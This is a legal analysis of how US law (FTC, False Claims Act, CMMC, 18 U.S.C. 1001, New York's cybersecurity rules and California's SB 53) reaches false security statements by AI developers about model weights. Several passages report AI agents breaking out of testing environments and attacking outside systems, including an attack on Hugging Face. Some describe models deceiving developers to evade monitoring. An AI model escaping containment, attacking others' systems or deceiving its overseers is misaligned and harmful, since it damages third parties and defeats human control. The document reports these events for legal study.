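The FTC suffered a more damaging defeat over money. For decades it had asked federal courts to make companies repay their customers, relying on a provision of its statute that allows injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision does not authorise monetary awards, and overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender. The FTC can still seek repayment for customers if a company has broken one of its specific rules, but it has none on the security of model weights. Otherwise it must generally win a final order through its own proceedings,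 then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. So although the FTC need not prove intent to establish deception, it must prove something close to scienter to recover money this way.

Once a company is under an FTC order, each violation could, as of January 2025, cost it up to $53,088, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A single failure that lasted a year would cost at most about $19.4 million, which is not much for a frontier developer. But the total could be much higher if the government counts each deceived customer as a violation.

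In 2010 the FTC accused Twitter of misleading users about its security after hackers had taken administrative control of the service. Twitter accepted an order without paying anything. It then told users it wanted their phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but also used them to target advertising. In 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking the order. Facebook had paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of an earlier order.

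An AI developer that makes false claims on its security page for the first time would therefore probably face 20 years of FTC supervision but little or no fine. Google and Meta already operate under FTC orders, but those orders concern users' personal information and would not obviously cover a false statement about model weights.

### Which statements by AI developers the FTC can reach

The FTC can act on statements in security pages, product claims and privacy policies because customers see them before they sign up. It is harder to establish whether customers care about the security of model weights. Someone who tells a chatbot about his divorce wants to know whether strangers can read the conversation, and a thief who copied only the weights would not normally get that conversation. The presumption that express claims are material would help the FTC, but a developer might rebut it with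 a survey of its subscribers. The FTC would have a stronger case if the customers were businesses that had paid for a version of the model trained on their own records, since a thief might be able to extract some of those records from the weights.

An unfairness claim faces a similar difficulty. The thieves in the Nomad case took customers' money, whereas model weights belong to the developer. The people most at risk from stolen weights, such as victims of a fraud run with the model, may never have used the product. The law may still cover them. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held a website liable for letting fraudsters create cheques on other people's bank accounts, although many of the victims had no dealings with the site. But Neovi's service produced the cheques itself, while a developer whose weights were stolen is several steps further from the fraud. The FTC does not appear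 to have tested this theory in a case about a stolen model.

The FTC probably cannot act on a confidential pre-training attestation to a government reviewer. No consumer reads it, so it cannot affect what any consumer buys. The same is true of an attestation to a private reviewer. But if the developer lied in that attestation and then advertised the review to customers, the FTC could act on the advertisement, much as investors could sue if the developer had cited the review to them.

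### The inquiry into AI companies

The FTC inquiry that an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It followed incidents in which AI agents left their testing environments and attacked outside systems. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency, in confirming the inquiry, did not say whether it had found any violation.

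The inquiry became more formal two weeks later, on 14 October, when the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that the agency uses to gather evidence before it decides whether to bring a case. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. Curi's source said that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could then compare what each company told the public with what its own records show, as they did with Drizly. The demands do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

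The incidents behind the inquiry involved models getting out, but a false security claim could also concern the theft of model weights. If a developer told customers that it tested its models on an isolated network when the network had a route to the internet, it misdescribed a barrier that may also have protected the weights. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested extending liability beyond false claims. According to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, he said developers should be liable for the harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

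Curi also reported that the agency planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations, which she did not name. If these include firms that evaluate models or audit security, the FTC could obtain a developer's confidential statements to them and compare those with the developer's public claims too. Companies must answer the demands under oath, so an executive who repeats a false attestation in a written answer risks a perjury charge as well as the obstruction charge that Sullivan faced.

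On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. State laws of this kind often allow fines for a first violation, and *AMG Capital* does not affect them. California's allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a developer made a false security claim to a million customers there, a state court could punish it far more heavily than the FTC can punish a first offender.

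## Security certifications signed for government agencies

The FTC probably cannot act on a confidential statement that no consumer reads, but other laws cover lies told directly to government agencies, which routinely ask for signed statements about security. The Pentagon requires contractors to attest to their cybersecurity before it awards them contracts, and New York's financial regulator collects a signed filing every year from the banks and insurers it supervises. These documents are more like a pre-training attestation than a web page is, because a named person signs a prescribed text for an official who will act on it.

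### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors billed the Union army for worthless or nonexistent goods during the Civil War. The Act now applies to anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the federal government, or knowingly uses a false statement that is material to such a claim. The plaintiff must prove a false statement or fraudulent conduct that involved scienter, was material, and caused the government to pay.

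The Act's definition of "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the plaintiff does not have to prove intent to defraud. The signer in the earlier hardware-key example who left the audit unopened in her inbox would therefore probably meet this definition, while her colleague who got a confident wrong answer would not. In a 2023 case against the grocery chain SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it actually believed. A contractor that thought it was breaking an ambiguous security rule cannot escape liability by having a lawyer find a more generous reading later.

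A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Since July 2025, the penalty has been between $14,308 and $28,619. Each invoice can count as a claim. A contractor that lied to win a contract and then billed monthly for five years has made 60 claims and would owe between about $860,000 and $1.7 million in penalties, even if the government could not prove any loss.

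A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf files under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. She normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if it does, and 25% to 30% if she pursues the case alone. Whistleblowers matter in security cases because outsiders seldom know about problems such as an incorrect access list. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that these suits are unconstitutional because whistleblowers exercise government power without being properly appointed. The ruling was appealed, and it conflicts with decisions of several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit. If it were upheld, the Justice Department could still sue in its own name, but it would learn of fewer false claims.

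### What counts as material

The leading case on materiality, the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), concerned a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor and disabled people, for treating a teenage girl who later died of a seizure. According to her parents' complaint, only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed, and the nurse who prescribed her medication had no authority to do so unsupervised.

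The clinic billed under codes for services such as family therapy. The Court held unanimously that such a bill can be false because it is a half-truth. Anyone reading the codes would assume that qualified staff had provided the therapy, but the clinic did not disclose that its staff were unqualified. The justices compared this to a job applicant whose CV lists a "retirement" that was really a prison term for bank fraud. By the same reasoning, a company that bills the Army for secure cloud storage without disclosing that it never switched on the security controls in the contract may have made a false claim, even if every statement on the bill is true.

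The omission must also be material, a standard the Court called "demanding". A requirement is not material just because the government labels it a condition of payment or because officials could have refused to pay. The main evidence is how officials respond to violations. If they consistently refuse to pay contractors who break a requirement, it is probably material. If they know about the violation and pay in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that it is not.

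The Court said that a supplier of guns that do not shoot cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the contract never required them to shoot. But a health contractor that ignores a clause requiring American-made staplers has not committed fraud if the government routinely pays contractors that use foreign ones. Cybersecurity clauses fall between these extremes, because they cover dozens of controls of very unequal importance, and for years agencies knowingly hired contractors that lacked some of them.

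### Aerojet Rocketdyne

Aerojet Rocketdyne makes engines for rockets and missiles. From November 2013, a Pentagon rule required contractors holding sensitive technical information to adopt specified security controls or explain what they were doing instead. In June 2014, Aerojet hired Brian Markus as its senior director for cybersecurity, compliance and controls.

That year an outside audit found that the company had 5 of the 59 required controls. Aerojet then sent the Army and other agencies a table that listed 10 as "in place and compliant". An auditing firm also broke into its network within four hours. Markus says that in July 2015 he refused to sign documents stating that the company now complied, and that he called its ethics hotline. Aerojet fired him in September. He sued under the False Claims Act in October, and continued alone after the Justice Department declined to take over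 the case in 2018. Markus, a security executive, was the accuser in this case, while the security executives at SolarWinds and Uber were defendants.

Aerojet's main defence was that it had told the agencies it was not fully compliant and they had hired it anyway, which is a strong argument under *Escobar*. Judge William Shubb of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected it at the first stage of the case, in his *Memorandum & Order re: Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2019). He held that a partial disclosure does not protect a company that withholds the worst of what it knows. A Pentagon official who had read Aerojet's letter thought compliance would be "a relatively simple matter" for the company, but he might have thought otherwise if he had seen the audit.

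Aerojet also argued that cybersecurity was not the purpose of the contracts, which were for missile defence and rocket engines. The judge answered that a contractor without the required protections might not be able to handle the technical data the work involved. When Aerojet argued that the whole defence industry fell short of the requirements, he replied that agencies could still care how far short each company fell. He distinguished a failed suit against Raytheon, in which the accuser had alleged general violations of contract terms, whereas Markus had identified false statements about particular controls.

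Once both sides had gathered evidence, each asked for judgment without a trial. In his *Memorandum and Order re: Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2022), Judge Shubb let the main claim, that Aerojet had obtained contracts by deception, go to a jury. He kept seven of the 18 contracts Markus had listed, excluding those awarded after the suit began and those that Markus could not show contained the security clauses. Aerojet did not explain the difference between 5 controls and 10.

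In 2013 an outside firm also reported four breaches in which "huge quantities of data" left the network of Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne, which later merged into Aerojet. Nothing showed that the company had told the agencies about them. The breaches strengthened Markus's case, but he could have pointed to the false table without them.

The two sides disagreed most about damages. Markus asked for just over $19 billion, triple the amount of every invoice paid under the contracts, as though the engines had been worthless. Aerojet said the government had received everything it paid for and lost nothing. The judge left the amount to the jury, but the parties settled on the second day of the trial. The Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million* reports that Markus received $2.61 million of the settlement, or 29%, and notes that liability was never determined.

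Aerojet paid less than 0.05% of what Markus had demanded. It is hard to put a dollar value on a broken security promise when the product works, and an AI developer would benefit from the same difficulty. If a model does what an agency bought it to do, the agency would struggle to say how much the developer's poor protection of the weights reduced the model's value.

### Georgia Tech and Illumina

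In October 2021, the Justice Department announced a programme to use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. The programme has continued under the second Trump administration. Its settlements include one with a university and one with a maker of laboratory equipment.

Georgia Tech's research arm had contracts with the Air Force and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Craig and Koza, two members of the university's cybersecurity team, sued in 2022. They alleged failures across "hundreds of contracts", according to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025). The Justice Department joined the suit in August 2024 but concentrated on the Astrolavos Lab, which researched cyber-defence. The main allegation was that the lab did not install, update or run anti-virus software on its computers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech,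 Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025). The government said the university had approved this to satisfy the professor in charge.

The second allegation concerned Georgia Tech's security score. Since late 2020, Pentagon contractors handling sensitive information have had to score themselves against 110 security requirements from a NIST publication. Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its campus. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide system to score, and that the 98 described a fictitious environment. A score, like a claimed security level, means little without a statement of which systems it covers.

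Georgia Tech denied the allegations, saying that no information had leaked and that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions. It settled for $875,000 in September 2025 (Justice Department, *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*) and admitted no liability. The whistleblowers received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement, according to The Record's *Georgia Tech settles with DOJ over allegations of lax cybersecurity*. The Health Care Compliance Association's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) called the settlement far smaller than expected and compared it with the $1.25 million that Pennsylvania State University had paid in a similar case.

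Illumina sold DNA-reading machines to federal agencies from February 2016 to September 2023, and the Justice Department alleged that throughout that time it had no adequate security programme for their software. Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025) reports further allegations that the company failed to fix vulnerabilities or support its product-security staff, and falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards. A former employee had brought the suit. Illumina denied the allegations and said it was settling to avoid cost and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*.

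The government contended in the settlement that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. The Act punishes false claims, and on the government's reasoning, an agency that pays for a product with certain protections and gets one without them is cheated when it pays. A later intrusion would only make the loss larger and easier to prove. No judge ruled on this argument in either case, because both defendants settled before trial. Judge Shubb came closest when he held that a jury could find Aerojet's table material, since an agency needs to know about security gaps to protect its information.

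### The Pentagon's yearly affirmation

After years of finding that contractors' cybersecurity scores were unreliable, the Pentagon built a stricter system, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It began adding CMMC requirements to new contracts on 10 November 2025 and plans to extend them in yearly steps until November 2028.

CMMC has three levels, which depend on how sensitive the information is:

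| Level | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | The 110 that Georgia Tech scored itself against | The contractor or, for more sensitive work, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, a senior official of the contractor must also sign an affirmation when the assessment is complete and once a year after that. The official affirms that the company has implemented and will maintain all applicable requirements for every system the assessment covers. At levels 2 and 3, the Pentagon therefore relies on a signature alone for two years out of three. A contractor whose affirmation has lapsed cannot win a contract that requires one.

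The wording combines a statement of fact with a promise. If a contractor lets a control lapse in March, that alone does not make the promise it made the previous November fraudulent, but its next affirmation will be false unless it restores the control first. Yearly renewal prevents a contractor from continuing to rely on a statement that was true only when it was made.

The word "all" also makes the affirmation easy to get wrong, since a single missing control makes it inaccurate. The rule gives companies a little leeway by letting them document and repair temporary faults, and *Escobar* should protect a contractor whose only fault is trivial. A contractor that lacked half the controls would find it much harder than Aerojet did to argue that the Pentagon did not care, because the Pentagon now refuses to award these contracts without a current affirmation.

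### A criminal case over cloud security

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of Danielle Hillmer over statements of this kind (*Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme*, 2025). Hillmer is a former manager at a Virginia contractor that ran a cloud platform for the Army and other agencies. The court documents do not name the company, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services.

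Cloud suppliers to the federal government go through FedRAMP, a programme in which an independent assessor tests a supplier's controls and agencies rely on the results. Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 Hillmer claimed the platform had required controls that she knew it lacked. They also allege that she hid deficiencies from the assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's real state during tests. She faces one count of major government fraud, two of wire fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Cloud Fraud* (2025). Each wire fraud count carries up to 20 years in prison.

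The charges remain allegations, and Hillmer had not stood trial when the law firm Wilson Sonsini published *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* on 13 January 2026. Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* presents the indictment as an escalation from civil suits to charges against individuals. That is fair, but the alleged conduct goes well beyond signing an inaccurate form, so even a conviction would create little risk for executives who sign one in good faith.

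The audit charge matters most for private reviewers. The statute (18 U.S.C. 1516) defines a federal auditor as anyone employed, even under contract, to perform an audit or quality inspection "for or on behalf of the United States", so a private firm can count. The defence may argue that a FedRAMP assessor falls outside this definition because the cloud supplier chooses and pays it. If the courts side with prosecutors, lying to a private assessor could be a crime whenever the assessor does checks on the government's behalf, as long as the company receives more than $100,000 a year in federal money.

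Wire fraud charges became easier to bring in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States*. A painting contractor had won work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The state got the painting it paid for, but the Court upheld the fraud conviction because the contractor had used a material lie to get the contract. A defendant who lied about security to win a contract can therefore no longer defend itself by arguing that the service worked and the customer lost nothing.

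### Lying to the federal government

The general ban on lying to the federal government, 18 U.S.C. 1001, applies even when there is no contract or payment. It covers knowingly and wilfully lying, using a document known to be false, and concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could have influenced the agency's decision. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone believed the lie or lost money by it. The maximum sentence is normally five years.

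A false statement can be a crime even if it reaches the government through a private party. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defence contractor lied on a security questionnaire, which his employer forwarded to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he actually knew the matter was federal. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it gave a private reviewer a false attestation on a form that says the reviewer will pass it to a federal agency.

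"Jurisdiction" covers more than the power to regulate. In another case that year, the Court held that it extends to any matter in which an agency has authority to act, including an FBI investigation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models by agreement with their developers, cannot forbid a training run. But assessing models is part of its official work, so lying to it during an assessment would probably fall under the statute.

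The government accepts that "wilfully" in the statute means the speaker knew that making the false statement was unlawful, so carelessness is not a crime. A contractor that never opened its security audit could owe large sums under the False Claims Act without being guilty of this offence. Many courts also acquit speakers whose statements were misleading but literally true. A developer that wrote "our weights are encrypted in storage" without mentioning that hundreds of people held the key might have told a half-truth under *Escobar* but committed no crime under this statute. Prosecutors could instead charge the developer with concealment, but courts generally require proof that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose what he hid.

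The statute does not cover a lie to a foreign government's laboratory or a state regulator unless the matter is also federal. Only federal prosecutors can enforce it. A whistleblower can report a violation but cannot sue under the statute or collect a share of any money recovered.

### The software form

From 2024 to 2026, federal agencies used something close to a standard security attestation for the whole software industry. It grew out of an order that President Biden signed in May 2021, five months after SolarWinds disclosed the Sunburst attack. The order led NIST to publish guidance on writing software securely (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). In 2022 and 2023, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to obtain attestations that their suppliers followed that guidance.

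The White House approved a common form in March 2024. The supplier's chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, signed it. The signer attested, among other things, that the company built its software in separate, protected environments, required multi-factor login to them, and checked its code for vulnerabilities with automated tools. A supplier that could not attest to a practice could still sell to an agency if it documented the gap and planned to fix it. The form carried a warning that false information might violate section 1001.

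On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. Its director, Russell Vought, called the policies "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, as quoted in MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. He also objected that they ignored insecure hardware. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the federal procurement rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

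Agencies may still ask for the form but no longer have to. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers, because each agency may now make different demands. Steve Lipner, who heads the software-security group SAFECode, disputed that the form had been a burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. He wrote that any company with a mature security programme would meet the underlying standard almost automatically, and that his group's main concern was that the form required too little. SAFECode's members are the kind of company he describes, so his view is weaker evidence about small suppliers.

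Withdrawing the form did not cancel the statements already made on it. A supplier that knowingly signed a false form in 2024 can still be prosecuted or sued. But under *Escobar* its lawyers would cite Vought's memorandum as evidence that the answers never mattered much to the government. The plaintiff could reply that the test is whether the statement mattered when the agency signed the contract or paid, as Judge Shubb held in the Aerojet case. An agency that wants to punish false attestations should therefore reject suppliers whose answers are unsatisfactory and keep a record of doing so.

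### New York's annual filing

New York's Department of Financial Services can bring a case over a false cybersecurity certification without showing that it paid anyone. It licenses banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and cryptocurrency firms, and since 2017 it has required most of them to run a cybersecurity programme and report on it. It will also oversee frontier AI developers when New York's AI law takes effect in January 2027.

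Under 23 NYCRR 500.17, each company must file one of two statements by 15 April each year. It can certify that it materially complied with the cybersecurity rules during the previous calendar year. Otherwise, it must acknowledge that it did not, identify every section it broke, describe the nature and extent of the violations, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that it has done so. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO must both sign. The certification must be based on records sufficient to demonstrate compliance, which the company must keep for five years.

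An amendment in November 2023 gave companies the option to acknowledge noncompliance. Before then, they could only certify compliance, so a company with a known gap had to sign a false statement or attract attention by filing nothing. The acknowledgement does not excuse the violation, but it lets a company report the gap truthfully, which makes a false certification harder to excuse. A chief executive who must sign alongside the CISO also has a reason to ask what the CISO knows, and a CISO's refusal to sign will be noticed.

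The department has penalised improper certifications since at least 2021:

- National Securities, a brokerage, paid $3 million in April 2021. It had certified compliance for 2019 although it had not finished introducing multi-factor login. It had also suffered four breaches and failed to report two of them.
- Carnival, the cruise company, which held licences to sell insurance, paid $5 million in June 2022 after four security incidents, including two ransomware attacks. The department found that its certifications for several years had been improper.
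- Robinhood's cryptocurrency business paid $30 million in August 2022, mostly over weak controls against money laundering. The department also found gaps in its cybersecurity programme and said it should not have certified compliance for 2019. The case came out of a routine examination and did not depend on a hack.

In each case the certification was one of several charges, so the penalty for the false certification alone is unclear. The department does treat it as a separate violation, and it does not have to prove scienter, because a company breaks the rule by certifying compliance it did not have. A signer who knew the filing was false could also face criminal charges, since New York makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement. The published cybersecurity penalties appear to have been imposed on companies, not on the people who signed.

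New York can require signed certifications and check them because the companies it regulates need a licence. They cannot decline to file, and the department can examine their records without waiting for a whistleblower. If a reviewer of AI training runs had no licensing power, it would have the signed statement but no way to check it.

### Where no public money is involved

The False Claims Act applies only to what AI developers sell to the government or receive from it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer lied about its cybersecurity to win such a contract, a whistleblower could sue over every invoice that followed.

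The statement would still have to matter to the purchase. The Pentagon's security clauses protect government information on a contractor's systems, but a developer's model weights are normally its own property and may be stored on a different network. A developer could truthfully affirm that it meets all 110 requirements on the machines that hold the Army's documents while guarding its weights poorly elsewhere. An agency that cared about the weights would have to require their protection in the contract. Asking about their security before each renewal would also help, because a court would then have evidence that the answer affected the agency's decision to pay.

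The amount a developer could owe also depends on the price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their products for $1. If a false statement about model weights had persuaded an agency to accept, triple the payment would be $3, and the penalty for a single claim would add at most $28,619.

A pre-training attestation given to a federal reviewer that pays the developer nothing would usually involve no claim under the False Claims Act. The developer might gain a great deal from lying, such as months of training that an objection would have delayed, but the Treasury would have lost no money and a whistleblower would have no case. Section 1001 would still apply if a prosecutor could prove that the signer knew the statement was false.

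## False-statement rules in frontier AI laws

California's SB 53 applies directly to AI developers, who can violate it by making a false statement even if nobody loses money. Most of the laws discussed so far apply to a false security statement only when someone has bought something, such as shares, a subscription or a missile engine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

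### Who counts as a frontier developer

The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations of computing power, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has "initiated the training of" one and intends to use that much computing power. The Act therefore does not cover a company that is still planning its first run of that size, or anything the company tells a reviewer before training begins. A developer that has already trained a model above the threshold is covered even before it starts its next run.

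A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, and only they can face the Act's civil penalties. A start-up with billions of dollars in funding and almost no revenue is also forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no penalty if it does.

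### What the framework must say about weights

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and ensures that staff carry out the plan. It must also describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" probably includes the weights of models that customers can use through a website but cannot download.

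The Act does not set a minimum level of security. A developer could satisfy this part of the law by writing that it keeps its weights on a password-protected server and then doing so. It can also weaken a promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years. The details needed to check a security promise, such as which servers hold the model weights and how many people can log in to them, are also the easiest to justify redacting. The public may see only a general description, but the attorney general could subpoena the rest.

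### The ban on false statements

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their own frameworks.

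The ban plainly covers a web page or an interview, and because it does not specify an audience, its wording also covers a confidential letter to a reviewer. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a developer might argue that a law with "transparency" in its title covers only public statements. But if the ban is as broad as its wording suggests, it reaches private attestations that securities law and the FTC would usually miss.

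Whether weight security falls under "catastrophic risk" depends on how the law defines the term. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

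The word "storage" suggests that careless handling of weights can create such a risk. A developer could reply that its model is too weak to cause a disaster even if stolen. That defense would not help a large developer accused of lying about its framework, because the framework must cover weight security regardless of what a thief could do with the model.

#### Good faith

The attorney general does not have to prove scienter, but the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

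The exemption covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable. In the earlier hardware-key example, the signer who was confidently given a wrong answer would probably qualify. The signer who did not open the audit probably would not, because even if she honestly believed her statement, that belief was hardly reasonable. In practice, the standard is close to negligence.

One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers must still discuss it in the framework and reports they are required to publish, which limits this effect. The objection is stronger for voluntary statements. A security chief who wants to blog about a new protection for model weights now has a lawyer checking every sentence for accuracy, while a rival who publishes only what is required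 avoids the extra review. The good-faith exemption should reassure the security chief if she has checked her facts.

### A control that nobody installed

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework in March that contains this sentence: "Our storage system blocks any copy of unreleased weights unless two people approve it." In June an engineer finds that nobody ever switched the block on, so any of the 60 people with access could have copied the weights without anyone's approval.

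The simplest charge is that the developer failed to comply with its own framework. The attorney general would have to prove that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework promised a control, and that the control was missing, but would not have to prove what anyone knew. The good-faith exemption would not help the developer, because it applies only to the ban on false statements. An honest mistake fixed within a week should still bring a smaller penalty, since the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

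The attorney general could also charge a false statement, because the sentence described a control that did not exist. He would have to show that the error was material, which should be easy because the block was meant to stop a single dishonest employee. The case would then probably depend on the exemption. The developer has a good defence if the executive who approved the text had written confirmation from the storage team, but no defence if he knew that the team did not plan to install the block until the autumn.

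The wording of the promise matters here too. If the framework had read "we will introduce two-person approval by December", it would have contained no false statement about an existing control, and the developer would not yet have broken its promise in June.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the Act does not define "violation." The attorney general might count the missing control and the false sentence separately, and add a third violation if the developer repeated the claim in a report on a model it released in May. The total would be at most $3 million, about 1.5% of the nearly $200 million that RAND gave as the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A penalty that size would not deter a developer that expected the lie to save it months. The developer might worry more about a court finding that it lied, because shareholders and other regulators could use that finding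 against it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Act does not provide for an injunction, but California's Unfair Competition Law does, and it treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The attorney general could therefore cite an SB 53 violation to seek an order requiring the developer to install the missing control.

### Employees who report it

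The engineer in that example would have some protection. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act. They may also report activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may not punish employees for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

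The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the Act's term for serious accidents and thefts. An engineer who secures the model weights probably qualifies, but a payroll clerk who happens to see the audit does not. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation to the government.

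Under SB 53, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover her lawyers' fees, but unlike a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, she gets no share of the penalty. A security engineer who blew the whistle would risk a well-paid career with no prospect of a payment that might make up for losing it.

### Complaints and enforcement so far

#### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made what appears to be the only prominent public accusation expressly under SB 53 so far. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released five days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described it as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own risk scale. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks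 and was treating it as "high" as a precaution.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with that rating, to keep the model from deceiving or working against its developers. It said OpenAI had released this model without them. OpenAI said those safeguards applied only to models that were also highly capable of working alone for long periods. It did not believe this model was, and acknowledged that the wording had been unclear. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The state does not appear to have taken any public action on the accusation.

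The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, and it did not involve stolen weights or a claim about security. But the same problem would affect weight security, because the developer writes the rule and also interprets it when accused of breaking it. If the case had reached court, either side could have won. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. A framework that specified exactly when each safeguard applies would avoid the argument, but a company choosing its own words has little reason to write one.

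#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, the agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists another category that might fit, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That category applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report the incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, which it had opposed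 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

If hackers copy a frontier model's weights, the developer likewise has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis.

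#### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. He sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

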